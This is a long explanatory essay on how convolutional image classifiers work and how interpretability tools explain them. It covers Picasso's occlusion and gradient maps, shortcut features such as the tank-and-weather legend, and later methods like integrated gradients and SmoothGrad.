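# Explaining what convolutional networks see: Picasso, later visualisation tools and the gap between human and machine perception

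## How a convolutional network classifies a picture, and what there is to explain

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and outputs a score for each class. American banks used such networks to read cheques in the 1990s. After one won the 2012 ImageNet contest in photograph recognition by a wide margin, they became the standard tool for image classification. Engineers judge a classifier mainly by its accuracy, the share of test pictures that get the right label. Accuracy doesn't show what in the picture led to the label, and sometimes the network relies on evidence no person would accept. In an old and possibly apocryphal story, a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Henderson and Rothe (2017) retold it to explain why they had built Picasso, a free visualisation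 tool.

Picasso's example network is VGG16, which Simonyan and Zisserman introduced as "configuration D" in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It is old and large, but its layout is so regular that a reader can follow a picture through it by hand.

### One photograph, from pixels to probabilities

VGG16 accepts a square of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so a photograph of a tank in a field enters as 150,528 numbers. The only preparation is to subtract the average colour of the training images from every pixel.

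The first layer then applies its filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, 3 × 3 in VGG16. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. This operation is convolution. For a single colour channel:

output(i, j) = bias + Σ weight(u, v) × pixel(i + u, j + v), summed over the nine cells of the filter.

Here is a patch of a grey image, dark on the left and bright on the right, with a filter that suits it:

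```
patch            filter
2  2  9  9  9    -1  0  1
2  2  9  9  9    -1  0  1
1  2  9  9  8    -1  0  1
```

With a bias of zero and the filter over the three left-hand columns, the rows give 7, 7 and 8, which add up to 22. One step to the right, the total is 21. After another step, the filter lies entirely on the bright side and the total is −1. The network then replaces every negative number with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves 22, 21 and 0. So this filter responds where the picture changes from dark to bright, going left to right, and hardly at all where the brightness is even. An edge from bright to dark would give a negative total, which ReLU would turn into zero, so the network needs another filter to detect it.

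A feature map is the grid of one filter's responses across the whole image. VGG16's first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 feature maps. Each filter in the second layer takes all 64 maps as input, so it can respond to combinations of edges. Later layers can respond to combinations of those combinations. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a browser-based teaching tool, gives edges as a typical early feature and car headlights as a typical late one.

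After every two or three convolutional layers, the network applies pooling, which divides each feature map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. VGG16 does this five times, shrinking the grid from 224 cells a side to 7, while the number of maps grows from 64 to 512. Each cell also comes to depend on a larger area of the photograph. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked 3 × 3 layers cover a 5 × 5 area and three cover 7 × 7. Pooling enlarges this area much faster, and by the thirteenth and last convolutional layer a single cell can depend on 196 × 196 of the original pixels. A strong response in that layer therefore indicates a broad region of the photograph but gives little information about the exact spot.

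This leaves 512 maps of 7 × 7, or 25,088 numbers. These pass through three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes every number from the layer before as input. The layers output 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 numbers in turn. The final 1,000 are the class scores, one for each category in the ImageNet contest, including "tank", "half-track" and "cannon".

A class score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the scores into probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

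probability of class c = exp(score of c) / Σ exp(score of k), summed over all classes k.

Suppose there were only three classes, with scores of 6 for tank, 4 for half-track and 3 for cannon. Their probabilities would be 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If the half-track score rose to 6, the tank's probability would drop to 49 per cent, even though the tank score, and the evidence for a tank that it represents, had not changed. An explanation of a class score can therefore differ from an explanation of a probability, so it matters which of the two a tool explains. The terms can be confusing because many engineers call the scores "logits", while Wang and colleagues use "class scores" for the probabilities that come out of the softmax.

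### What training keeps

VGG16 has 138 million weights, including biases, all set by training rather than by hand. Simonyan and Zisserman first trained a shallower network from random weights, then copied seven of its layers into VGG16 as a starting point and gave the layers in between random weights. They trained VGG16 on 1.3 million labelled photographs, in batches of 256, passing through all of them 74 times. For each photograph, the training procedure computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. For a photograph of a tank, the error is 0.17 if the network gives "tank" 84 per cent and 0.72 if it gives 49 per cent. The procedure then works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. The finished network, averaging its output over several sizes of each picture,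 put the wrong class first for 24.8 per cent of the validation photographs and left the right class out of its top five for 7.5 per cent.

The error formula contains only a label and a probability, so training favours any property of the images that lowers the error, whether or not it has to do with gun barrels or caterpillar tracks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise by defining a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the feature is useful to degree ρ if the average of label × *f*(image) is at least ρ. Suppose half the photographs in a collection contain a tank and are labelled +1, and that 95 per cent of the tank photographs have an overcast sky and 95 per cent of the others a sunny one. A feature equal to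 +1 for overcast and −1 for sunny then has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A feature can be useful in this sense even if people cannot name it or see it.

They also showed how much a network can do with features that people cannot see. They started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a random target class, altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice until an ordinary trained network assigned the picture to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3 per cent of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. The alterations might have included some visible evidence of the target class, so a harsher version of the experiment is more informative.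 In that version, each class received one fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

Not every such alteration necessarily exploits a real regularity in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", alterations that only exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for that possibility. Their experiment depends only on some of the invisible features being useful, and the test scores are good evidence that some are.

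When several features would do, training tends to favour the simple ones. This is partly because the error formula makes the pressure to raise the correct class's score proportional to one minus its probability. If the sky alone already gives "tank" 99 per cent, hardly any pressure remains to learn about tracks, except from the few photographs in which the sky misleads. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a toy network with two layers and no convolution. In their data the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input nearly always agrees with the label. The network learns the third input first and exponentially fast, and the true rule stays suppressed, even when there is enough data to learn that rule if the third input were absent. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy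 tends to 100 per cent on the typical cases and to zero on the exceptions. The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare. Where they remain a constant share of the data, the paper offers only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule while also keeping the shortcut.

### Proxy features and the held-out test

Henderson and Rothe call the sky in the tank story a proxy feature, one that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the label means. Much of the literature uses the term "shortcut" instead, following *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020).

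The usual safeguard in machine learning is to set some images aside at random before training and measure accuracy on them. This can expose a network that has memorised its training pictures, but it cannot expose one that relies on a proxy feature, because the random split puts the proxy in both sets equally often. In the imaginary collection above, a network that used only the sky would score about 95 per cent on both the training and the held-out photographs. Testing it on ten thousand more photographs from the same source would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not reveal the proxy.

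Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on test images made the same way. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than guessing, so it had used position. Their network was fully connected. They note that the design of a convolutional network would prevent this particular shortcut, since it applies the same filters everywhere. It could still use other shortcuts.

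One of these is how the file was saved. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 different JPEG settings and linked each class to one setting, weakly in some versions of the dataset and strongly in others. They trained a ResNet50, a common convolutional network, on each version. The stronger the link, the better the network did on test images compressed by the same scheme, but at the stronger levels its accuracy on the original test images fell noticeably. Someone who saw only the results on the matching test set would have concluded that the network was improving. The researchers created this link, but they also found a weak one already present in ImageNet.

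### Two gaps between the network and a person

The JPEG experiment involves two problems that are easy to confuse. The first, the evidence gap, is that the network used compression traces, while a person would have used the objects in the photograph. The second, the understanding gap, is that a person inspecting the photographs would have had great trouble finding out what the network used, since compression traces are largely invisible.

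Either can occur alone. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them has an evidence gap, but anyone can discover this by testing it on a picture of a cow at the beach. Conversely, a network might recognise a tank by its tracks and gun barrel, as a person would, and someone examining its 138 million weights could still have no idea that it did. The same problem can arise with animals. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell.

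Ilyas and colleagues think the gaps must close together for one kind of feature, patterns that people cannot perceive. As long as a network relies on such patterns, they argue, no explanation can be both meaningful to a person and faithful to the network, so the remedy has to come in training. That is persuasive for imperceptible patterns but has little bearing on grass or weather, which people can recognise once somebody points them out. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use the imperceptible patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them. If so, better instruments might be all that is missing, but if not, the evidence gap would remain even with a perfect explanation.

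A gap between the evidence a network uses and the evidence people use is not always a fault. In medical imaging, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, the aim may be to do better than people, and a network limited to what doctors already look for is unlikely to do that.

### Three questions an explanation may answer

The question "Why did the network classify this picture as a tank?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may be useless for the others.

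A heatmap is any picture that marks how much each part of an image mattered to the network's decision. It addresses the question of where in the image the evidence lay. Both of Picasso's displays are heatmaps.

A heatmap can show where the network responded without showing which feature it responded to. A bright patch over the tracks could mean that the network responded to their shape, to the texture of the metal, or to the alternation of dark links and bright gaps. Some features also have no particular location. A compression trace, for example, runs through the whole photograph, so a heatmap is the wrong tool for showing it.

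**Would the decision change without it?** Answering this requires removing the evidence and running the network again. In the three-class example, losing the tracks might lower the tank score from 6 to 5. The probability would then fall from 84 to 67 per cent, but the label would stay the same. Evidence can also be redundant. If either the tracks or the gun barrel is enough, covering only one doesn't change the decision, and a person who covers them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The answer also depends on what replaces the missing part, because the network responds to the replacement too, even if it is a grey square.

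Few methods keep all of this separate. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) comes close. It distinguishes which shortcut features a trained model uses from where they appear in the image, then tests whether intervening on those regions changes the model's performance.

### Convolutional networks beside vision transformers

Since about 2020 convolutional networks have had an alternative, the vision transformer, which now underlies many of the large general-purpose image models. It cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Learned weightings, called attention, then combine information from patches anywhere in the image from the first layer onwards, whereas a convolutional network has to build up from neighbouring pixels. Convolutional designs are still in use, including a modernised one called ConvNeXt.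 Both families have the problem of proxy features. Stojnić and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and several vision transformers were sensitive to traces left by compression and by the camera. Many of the methods for explaining convolutional networks also work on transformers. Covering part of a picture and recording the change requires only an input and an output, and a gradient map, made from the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, requires only a differentiable network. Methods that read the feature maps of a convolutional layer need adapting, usually by arranging the transformer's patches back into a grid.

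## Checking a classifier with Picasso: occlusion maps and gradient maps

Henderson and Rothe introduce Picasso with a story about tanks, which comes from a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his version, US Army researchers take 200 photographs, 100 of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train a neural network on 50 of each. The network classifies the other 100 correctly. They hand it to the Pentagon, where it does no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest on sunny days, including those they held out for testing.

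### Where the tank story comes from

The story is probably untrue. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty retellings, which contradict one another on almost every point. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus printed in 1992, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's account. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. In another version, the network relies on the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer came back after lunch. In others, it separates American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. One man remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984. Nobody names the researchers or cites a report of the failure, and the only sources given are earlier retellings.

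Engineers did work on recognising tanks in the early 1960s. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, Kanal and Randall (1964) described a two-level statistical classifier they had developed at the Philco Corporation to find targets in aerial photographs. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method had worked well enough on tanks that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. He did not mention any problem caused by the weather.

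In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Branwen suggests that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, that people in the audience repeated Fredkin's objection until it was taken for a finding, and that military secrecy kept anyone from correcting it. This fits the dates, but Fredkin didn't name the speaker in his email, so the link to Kanal and Randall is a guess.

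If the guess is right, the original system was unlikely to have made the mistake. A 1962 report from the same project describes a preparatory step called a Laplacian, which roughly replaces each pixel with the difference between it and its neighbours. Brightening the whole photograph by a fixed amount does not change those differences.

Branwen also doubts that a modern convolutional network would fail in this way. Engineers often standardise the brightness of each picture and train on randomly brightened and darkened copies, and they usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from ImageNet. These reasons are sensible, but they don't all apply to every network. For example, VGG16's preprocessing subtracts the same average colour from every photograph, which leaves a dark photograph darker than a bright one. The story is still a useful thought experiment because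 it describes a proxy feature spread over a whole picture, and we can work out what Picasso would show for it.

### How Picasso works

Merantix, a Berlin company that trained networks for driving, advertising and medical imaging, built Picasso so that it could inspect all of them with one tool. Picasso is a web application written in Python with Flask, a library for building small web servers. The user starts it on their own computer, opens it in a browser, uploads pictures and chooses an occlusion map, a gradient map (which Picasso calls a saliency map) or a list of class probabilities. It can load networks saved from TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning library, or from Keras, a simpler interface to it. The package includes VGG16 and two small networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection.

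To inspect a network of their own, users have to supply three Python functions, which the developers describe in Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Picasso*:

- `preprocess` turns an uploaded picture into the array of numbers that the network accepts. For the digit readers, it converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to 28 × 28 pixels and divides every value by 255.
- `postprocess` folds the flattened output of an intermediate layer back into the shape of an image, which the gradient map needs.
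- `decode_prob` attaches the names of the classes to the network's output probabilities.

An error in `preprocess` is easy to make and hard to notice. If the engineers subtracted an average colour during training and the function omits that step, Picasso will still draw its maps, but they will show how the network responds to a kind of input it wasn't trained on. According to Picasso's *Using your own models*, the network must also have one definite entry point and one definite exit, accept any number of pictures at a time, and require no other input.

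Adding a new visualisation to Picasso takes two files, a Python class and an HTML template with the same name, and no changes to the rest of the program. Picasso's *Making your own visualizations* uses the example of a display that lists the most probable classes. The Python class has one essential method, which receives the uploaded pictures, runs the network on them and returns the results. The template arranges these results on the page. If the Python class also lists permitted settings, such as whether to show one, two or three classes, Picasso generates a page of options from the list.

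Similar tools existed before Picasso. Henderson and Rothe compare it with the Deep Visualization Toolbox and keras-vis, both of which could already produce gradient maps, and with TensorBoard, which displays a network's structure and training progress. They objected that not all of these came with a web application, and they wanted one to which they could easily add displays. Both techniques they included in Picasso were already several years old.

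### What became of it, and what people use instead

The project was active only briefly. Henderson and Rothe put the first version on the Python package index in May 2017 and version 0.2.0, the last release listed there, on 7 June. Two days later Burger (2017), in *Eclipse Picasso*, proposed moving the project to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software. Burger describes Picasso as a joint effort of Merantix and the engineering company Bosch, and argues that makers of self-driving cars need to understand their networks before they can validate them. The foundation accepted the proposal, but its project page lists no releases and only one review, which created the project in July 2017. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source code, the repository was last changed on 12 March 2018. In May 2025 it had about a thousand stars on GitHub and 19 open issues.

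Picasso is now a historical tool. Its code runs networks through TensorFlow "sessions", which TensorFlow 2 dropped from ordinary use in 2019, so anyone who wants to try it will probably need an old version of TensorFlow.

These methods are easy to find in other tools. Most researchers now use the PyTorch framework, and Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, includes an occlusion function with adjustable patch, stride and fill. XAITK-Saliency's *Tutorial* shows how to make occlusion maps for a classifier whose internals the user cannot access. Keras users can use ELI5, but its *Explaining Keras image classifier predictions with Grad-CAM* covers a later method, Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the feature maps of a convolutional layer. That tutorial's code works with TensorFlow 2.19, released in 2025.

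### Covering the picture one patch at a time

Picasso's occlusion map follows Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a network had really located the object in a photograph or was relying on the surroundings. Their procedure needs nothing from the network except its output:

1. Run the network on the untouched picture and note the probability of the class in question.
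2. Cover a square patch in the top left corner with plain grey.
3. Run the network again and record the new probability.
4. Move the patch to the right by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat. At the end of the row, move down by one stride and start again from the left.
5. Arrange the recorded values in a grid and lay it over the picture.

The importance of a patch is then

drop(patch) = probability(picture) − probability(picture with the patch covered).

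Captum computes this difference, so a large value marks a part that mattered. Picasso instead displays the probability that remains after a part is covered, so bright areas are those where covering changed little, and the important parts are dark. In most other heatmaps bright means important, and anyone who assumes the same of Picasso's occlusion maps will read them backwards. The mistake is even easier to make because bright does mean important in Picasso's own gradient maps.

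The user chooses the patch size, the stride and the fill. With a 224 × 224 picture, a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16, the patch takes (224 − 32) / 16 + 1 = 13 positions along each side, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 runs. The table gives the same calculation for some other settings.

| Patch (pixels) | Stride | Positions per side | Runs | Share of picture covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 16 | 13 | 169 | 2.0% |
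| 32 × 32 | 1 | 193 | 37,249 | 2.0% |
| 11 × 11 | 3 | 72 | 5,184 | 0.24% |
| 50 × 50 | 20 | 10, the last cut short | 100 | 5.0% |

Captum's default stride is 1, which requires more than 37,000 runs. The 11-pixel patch is the example in *Occluder Map*, part of DNNBrain, a toolkit for comparing networks with brains. The 50-pixel window with a stride of 20 is the default in XAITK-Saliency's *SlidingWindow*. The right patch size depends on the object one is looking for. A small patch gives a finer map but may cover too little of the object to affect the output, while a large one has more effect but can't separate the gun barrel from the turret beneath it.

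When the stride is smaller than the patch, the positions overlap. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16, most pixels fall under four positions, but a pixel in the corner falls under only one. Captum gives each pixel the average of the drops from the patches that covered it, so values in the corners are based on fewer drops than values in the middle. With the 50-pixel window and a stride of 20, some pixels along a row fall under two positions and their neighbours under three. If a program adds the drops instead of averaging them, this uneven coverage produces stripes that have nothing to do with the network.

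#### What to put in place of the missing part

The fill of the occluding square causes more trouble than its geometry. A plain grey square has four straight edges and an even interior, which few photographs contain, and the network responds to those as well. The probability may drop because the square covers evidence or because the square itself resembles something else.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used a grey patch. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues instead filled the patch with random pixel values, which avoids a uniform surface but adds texture. Captum fills the patch with zeros by default, and the colour this produces depends on how the images were preprocessed. Zero is the average colour of the training photographs for VGG16, which has that average subtracted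 from its inputs, and black for a network whose inputs run from 0 to 1.

The colour of the occluding patch can affect the map. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object* reports that standard convolutional networks such as ResNet recognised objects noticeably better behind coloured obstructions than behind black ones. Transformers and recent convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt did about equally well with both. On older networks, black patches may therefore make every part of an object look more important than it is. A simple precaution is to repeat the map with two or three different fills and trust only the dark areas that appear in all of them.

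Sometimes a fill produces a natural-looking picture. MNIST digits are white on black, so a black patch over the left side of an 8 leaves no visible trace and makes the digit look very like a 3. A network that then outputs "3" has classified the altered picture correctly. The resulting drop in the probability of "8" measures the difference between an 8 and a 3 more than the total evidence for an 8.

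#### When a drop in probability misleads

Picasso records probabilities, which hardly change when they are already close to 100 per cent. Suppose a patch lowers the class score for "tank" by 1 and leaves all the other scores unchanged. A "tank" probability of 94 per cent would fall to 85, but one of 99.9 per cent would fall only to 99.7. The second map would look almost blank, even though the patch removed the same amount of evidence in both cases. Recording the class score instead of the probability avoids this.

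Redundant evidence is harder to deal with. Let "tracks" and "barrel" each be 1 when that part is visible and 0 when it is covered, and suppose a network computes

tank score = 6 × min(1, tracks + barrel).

Covering either part alone leaves the score at 6, while covering both lowers it to 0. If the patches are too small to cover both parts at once, the occlusion map will be flat. One could cover two positions at a time, but 169 positions make 14,196 pairs, and this would still fail if there were three redundant parts.

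Despite these problems, the method is still used, largely because its result is easy to explain to someone who knows nothing about networks. The Alan Turing Institute's *Occlusion Sensitivity* suggests it for finding which regions of a chest X-ray a pneumonia detector depends on. A doctor can understand "we covered this part and the network's confidence fell" without any mathematics, and the statement is an accurate description of what happened. Mistakes arise when people conclude that the network doesn't use a part of the image because covering it had no effect.

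### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed a much faster kind of map. It gives every pixel a value according to how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would change the class score. If S is the score of the chosen class and I(i, j, k) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j in colour channel k, the map is

M(i, j) = the largest of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, k)| over the three colour channels k.

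The program computes the derivatives by backpropagation, the procedure that finds how to adjust the weights in training, but continues it back to the pixels. This takes one run forwards and one backwards, compared with 169 runs for the occlusion map in the example. There is also no patch to choose and no fill to distort the result.

The edge filter in the earlier example, with weights of −1, 0 and 1 in each row, shows what the derivative measures. Where the filter's total is positive, raising a pixel in its right-hand column by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, so the derivative for that pixel is 1. It is 0 for pixels in the middle column and −1 for those in the left-hand column. At the position where the total was −1, ReLU set the output to zero. A slight change to any pixel leaves it at zero, so every derivative there is zero. The gradient map therefore depends on which filters are active for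 a given photograph, and it can change completely from one photograph to the next.

The formula also takes absolute values, which discards the sign. Lightening a pixel that appears bright on the map could therefore either raise or lower the tank score.

The derivative measures the effect of small changes, which is different from the importance of what is there. In the network with redundant parts, tracks + barrel equals 2 and the score stops rising at 1, so slightly fading either part has no effect. The gradient is zero for both, so the gradient map shows neither part, just like the occlusion map.

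Many weak effects can also add up. For example, a photograph might have 1,000 pixels of track with a derivative of 1 each and 30,000 pixels of sky with a derivative of 0.05 each. The map would show bright tracks and a nearly black sky. If every pixel became brighter by 0.1, the tracks would contribute 1,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 100 to the change in the score, and the sky would contribute 30,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 150. The sky would have the larger effect because all of it changes together, as a real sky does when the weather changes.

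Picasso's developers describe their gradient map as the derivative of the class prediction. If a program differentiates the class probability instead of the class score, the map also depends on the gradients of the other classes' scores, so a pixel can be highlighted for "tank" only because it affects the score for "half-track".

### The published demonstration

Henderson and Rothe tried both maps on VGG16 with an American photograph of Renault FT tanks from 1918. The network gave "tank" a probability of 94 per cent. In the occlusion map, the sky is very bright because VGG16 still classified the image as "tank" when any patch of sky was covered. The area around the treads is dark because covering them made the probability of "tank" much lower. In the gradient map, the brightest pixels are mostly on the tank and the surroundings are largely dark. Henderson and Rothe take this as a good indication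 that the network was classifying by "tank-like" features and not by the weather.

Covering part of the tread also raised the probability of "half-track", a vehicle with tracks at the back and ordinary wheels in front. When given a photograph of a real half-track, VGG16 gave that label a high probability unless a patch hid the wheels, which made "tank" more likely. This is the most interesting part of the demonstration because a person might make the same errors. Someone who could see only the rear half of a half-track might also call it a tank.

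The rise in the probability of "half-track" does not by itself show that covering the tread raised the network's raw score for that class, though, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the network began with 94 per cent for tank, 4 for half-track and 2 for everything else, and covering the tread lowered only the raw score for tank, by 2. The probability of "half-track" would rise from 4 to 21 per cent although its own score had not changed. Comparing the raw scores before and after would show whether the half-track score also rose, but the published account gives only probabilities.

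A larger problem is the choice of network. VGG16 was trained on the general ImageNet collection, not on photographs of tanks on cloudy days and forests on sunny ones, and the developers remark that they already knew it was good at recognising tanks. The demonstration therefore shows that the maps look reassuring when the network is probably sound. Testing whether they would have helped the Army would require training a network on photographs with the weather bias and seeing whether the maps look any different.

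### A brightness detector that neither map exposes

We can work through a very simple weather detector by hand. It averages the brightness of all 50,176 pixels in a photograph, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and answers "sunny" when the mean is above 0.5, so it classifies a photograph with a mean of 0.7 as sunny.

A black 32-pixel patch covers 2 per cent of the picture. Even if everything beneath it were pure white, the mean would fall only to 0.68, and the answer would still be "sunny". This holds for all 169 positions, so the occlusion map is flat. In an evenly lit photograph, a patch would have to cover about 29 per cent of the picture, a square of 120 pixels a side, to change the answer. A patch that large would change it at every position, so the map would still be flat.

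The gradient map is no more useful, because it is uniform. If the classifier's score is the mean minus 0.5, every pixel has the same derivative, 1/50,176. If its output is only yes or no, every derivative is zero.

Henderson and Rothe point out that in the published demonstration, VGG16 still classified the image as a tank when patches of sky were covered. A brightness detector would also keep its answer, although the sky may be most of what it measures. Only the dark treads on the occlusion map count against the weather explanation, because a pure brightness detector would not react to them so strongly. But a network that used both the treads and the overall brightness could produce the same map, with dark treads and a bright sky, and still fail when the weather changed.

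Branwen is more hopeful about heatmaps, arguing that if a map doesn't focus on the tank at all, an engineer will wonder how the network is classifying the picture. A flat map should raise that question, but it doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the network. The network that can recognise a tank from either its tracks or its barrel also produces a flat map, and so does one that is 99.9 per cent sure of its answer.

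In practice the map may not look flat, because many programs stretch its range of values to run from black to white. Suppose the brightness detector outputs a probability that rises smoothly with the mean and is 98.2 per cent for this photograph.[^] A black patch over bright sky (0.9) might lower it by 0.8 of a percentage point, and one over a dark tank (0.3) by 0.2. On a fixed scale from 0 to 100, nobody would see the difference. If the map were stretched to full contrast, the sky would appear to matter and the tank would not. This would rightly suggest that the detector isn't recognising the tank, but only because the patches were black. With white patches, the largest changes would appear over the tank, and the engineer would probably conclude that the classifier was working properly.

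Darkening the whole photograph by 30 per cent is a far simpler test that would expose this classifier in one run. The mean brightness falls from 0.7 to 0.49, so the answer changes, although every object is as recognisable as before. But people would think to try this only if they already suspected brightness, and heatmaps were attractive because they might reveal a problem that nobody had suspected.

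Heatmaps have done that when the proxy appears in a specific part of the image. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student assistants photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that varied from day to day, so each class had its own pattern. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich afterwards advised randomising the order of the photographs, even without knowing what problem this might prevent. Doing so would have broken the link between bubbles and insect classes before training, as well as the link between weather and tanks in the tank photographs.

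## Choosing among the later heatmap methods

The gradient map, like the occlusion map, misses redundant evidence. It also tends to be noisy, with bright pixels scattered over areas that look irrelevant to a person. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers published eight well-known methods that each fix some of these faults. The methods differ in how much access to the network they need, how many times they run it and what their maps measure.

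### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient map misses evidence when the score has already stopped rising, a problem known as saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

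Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of evidence. The program fades the picture in from the baseline in small steps and computes the gradient at each one. For pixel *i*, with value x(i) in the picture and b(i) in the baseline,

importance(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × average of ∂S/∂x(i) on the straight line from baseline to picture.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average gradient is 0.5, so the importance is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

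Integrated gradients also works on the network with redundant parts, whose tank score is 6 × min(1, tracks + barrel). If both parts fade in together, the score rises until each is half visible and then stays constant. Each part has an average derivative of 3 and so receives an importance of 3, while the two older maps gave it none. But a network that computed 3 × tracks + 3 × barrel would produce the same map, even though covering the barrel would halve that network's score and leave the redundant network's score unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain interactions between features.

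The importances should add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline. If they don't, the steps were too coarse. Using 20 to 300 steps usually brings the sum within 5 per cent of that difference, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose a dark pixel on the tank's tracks has a value of 0.1, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a derivative of −4 all along the path, so darkening it raises the tank score.

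| Baseline | Calculation | Importance for "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | (0.1 − 0) × −4 | −0.4 |
| Grey (0.5) | (0.1 − 0.5) × −4 | +1.6 |
| White (1) | (0.1 − 1) × −4 | +3.6 |

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a completely black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network does with it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. They used black images, but noise also meets both conditions. Anyone explaining a picture of a dark object should try at least one other baseline. With that precaution, integrated gradients is a good choice when the size of each contribution matters, for instance when measuring how much of the tank score came from the sky.

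### Noisy gradients: SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the noise in gradient maps comes from meaningless local jumps in the derivative. They altered a photograph so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference, and the network kept the right label throughout, yet the derivative for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. Their method makes *n* copies of the picture, adds random noise to each and averages the gradient maps:

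smoothed map = (1/n) × Σ gradient map(picture + noise).

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. SmoothGrad is useful when a gradient map is too speckled to read, but it doesn't fix saturation. In the min(x, 1) example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would almost never lower x from 2 to below 1, so the average gradient would still be 0. One can smooth integrated gradients instead, but 50 copies with 50 steps each require 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes.

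A cleaner map isn't necessarily a more faithful one. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the scattered pixels might matter to the network, and they compared the methods by looking at the maps for 200 images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also finds that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of values an image can have. The gradients at those impossible values add noise of their own, with a proportion as high as 12.6 per cent in its experiment.

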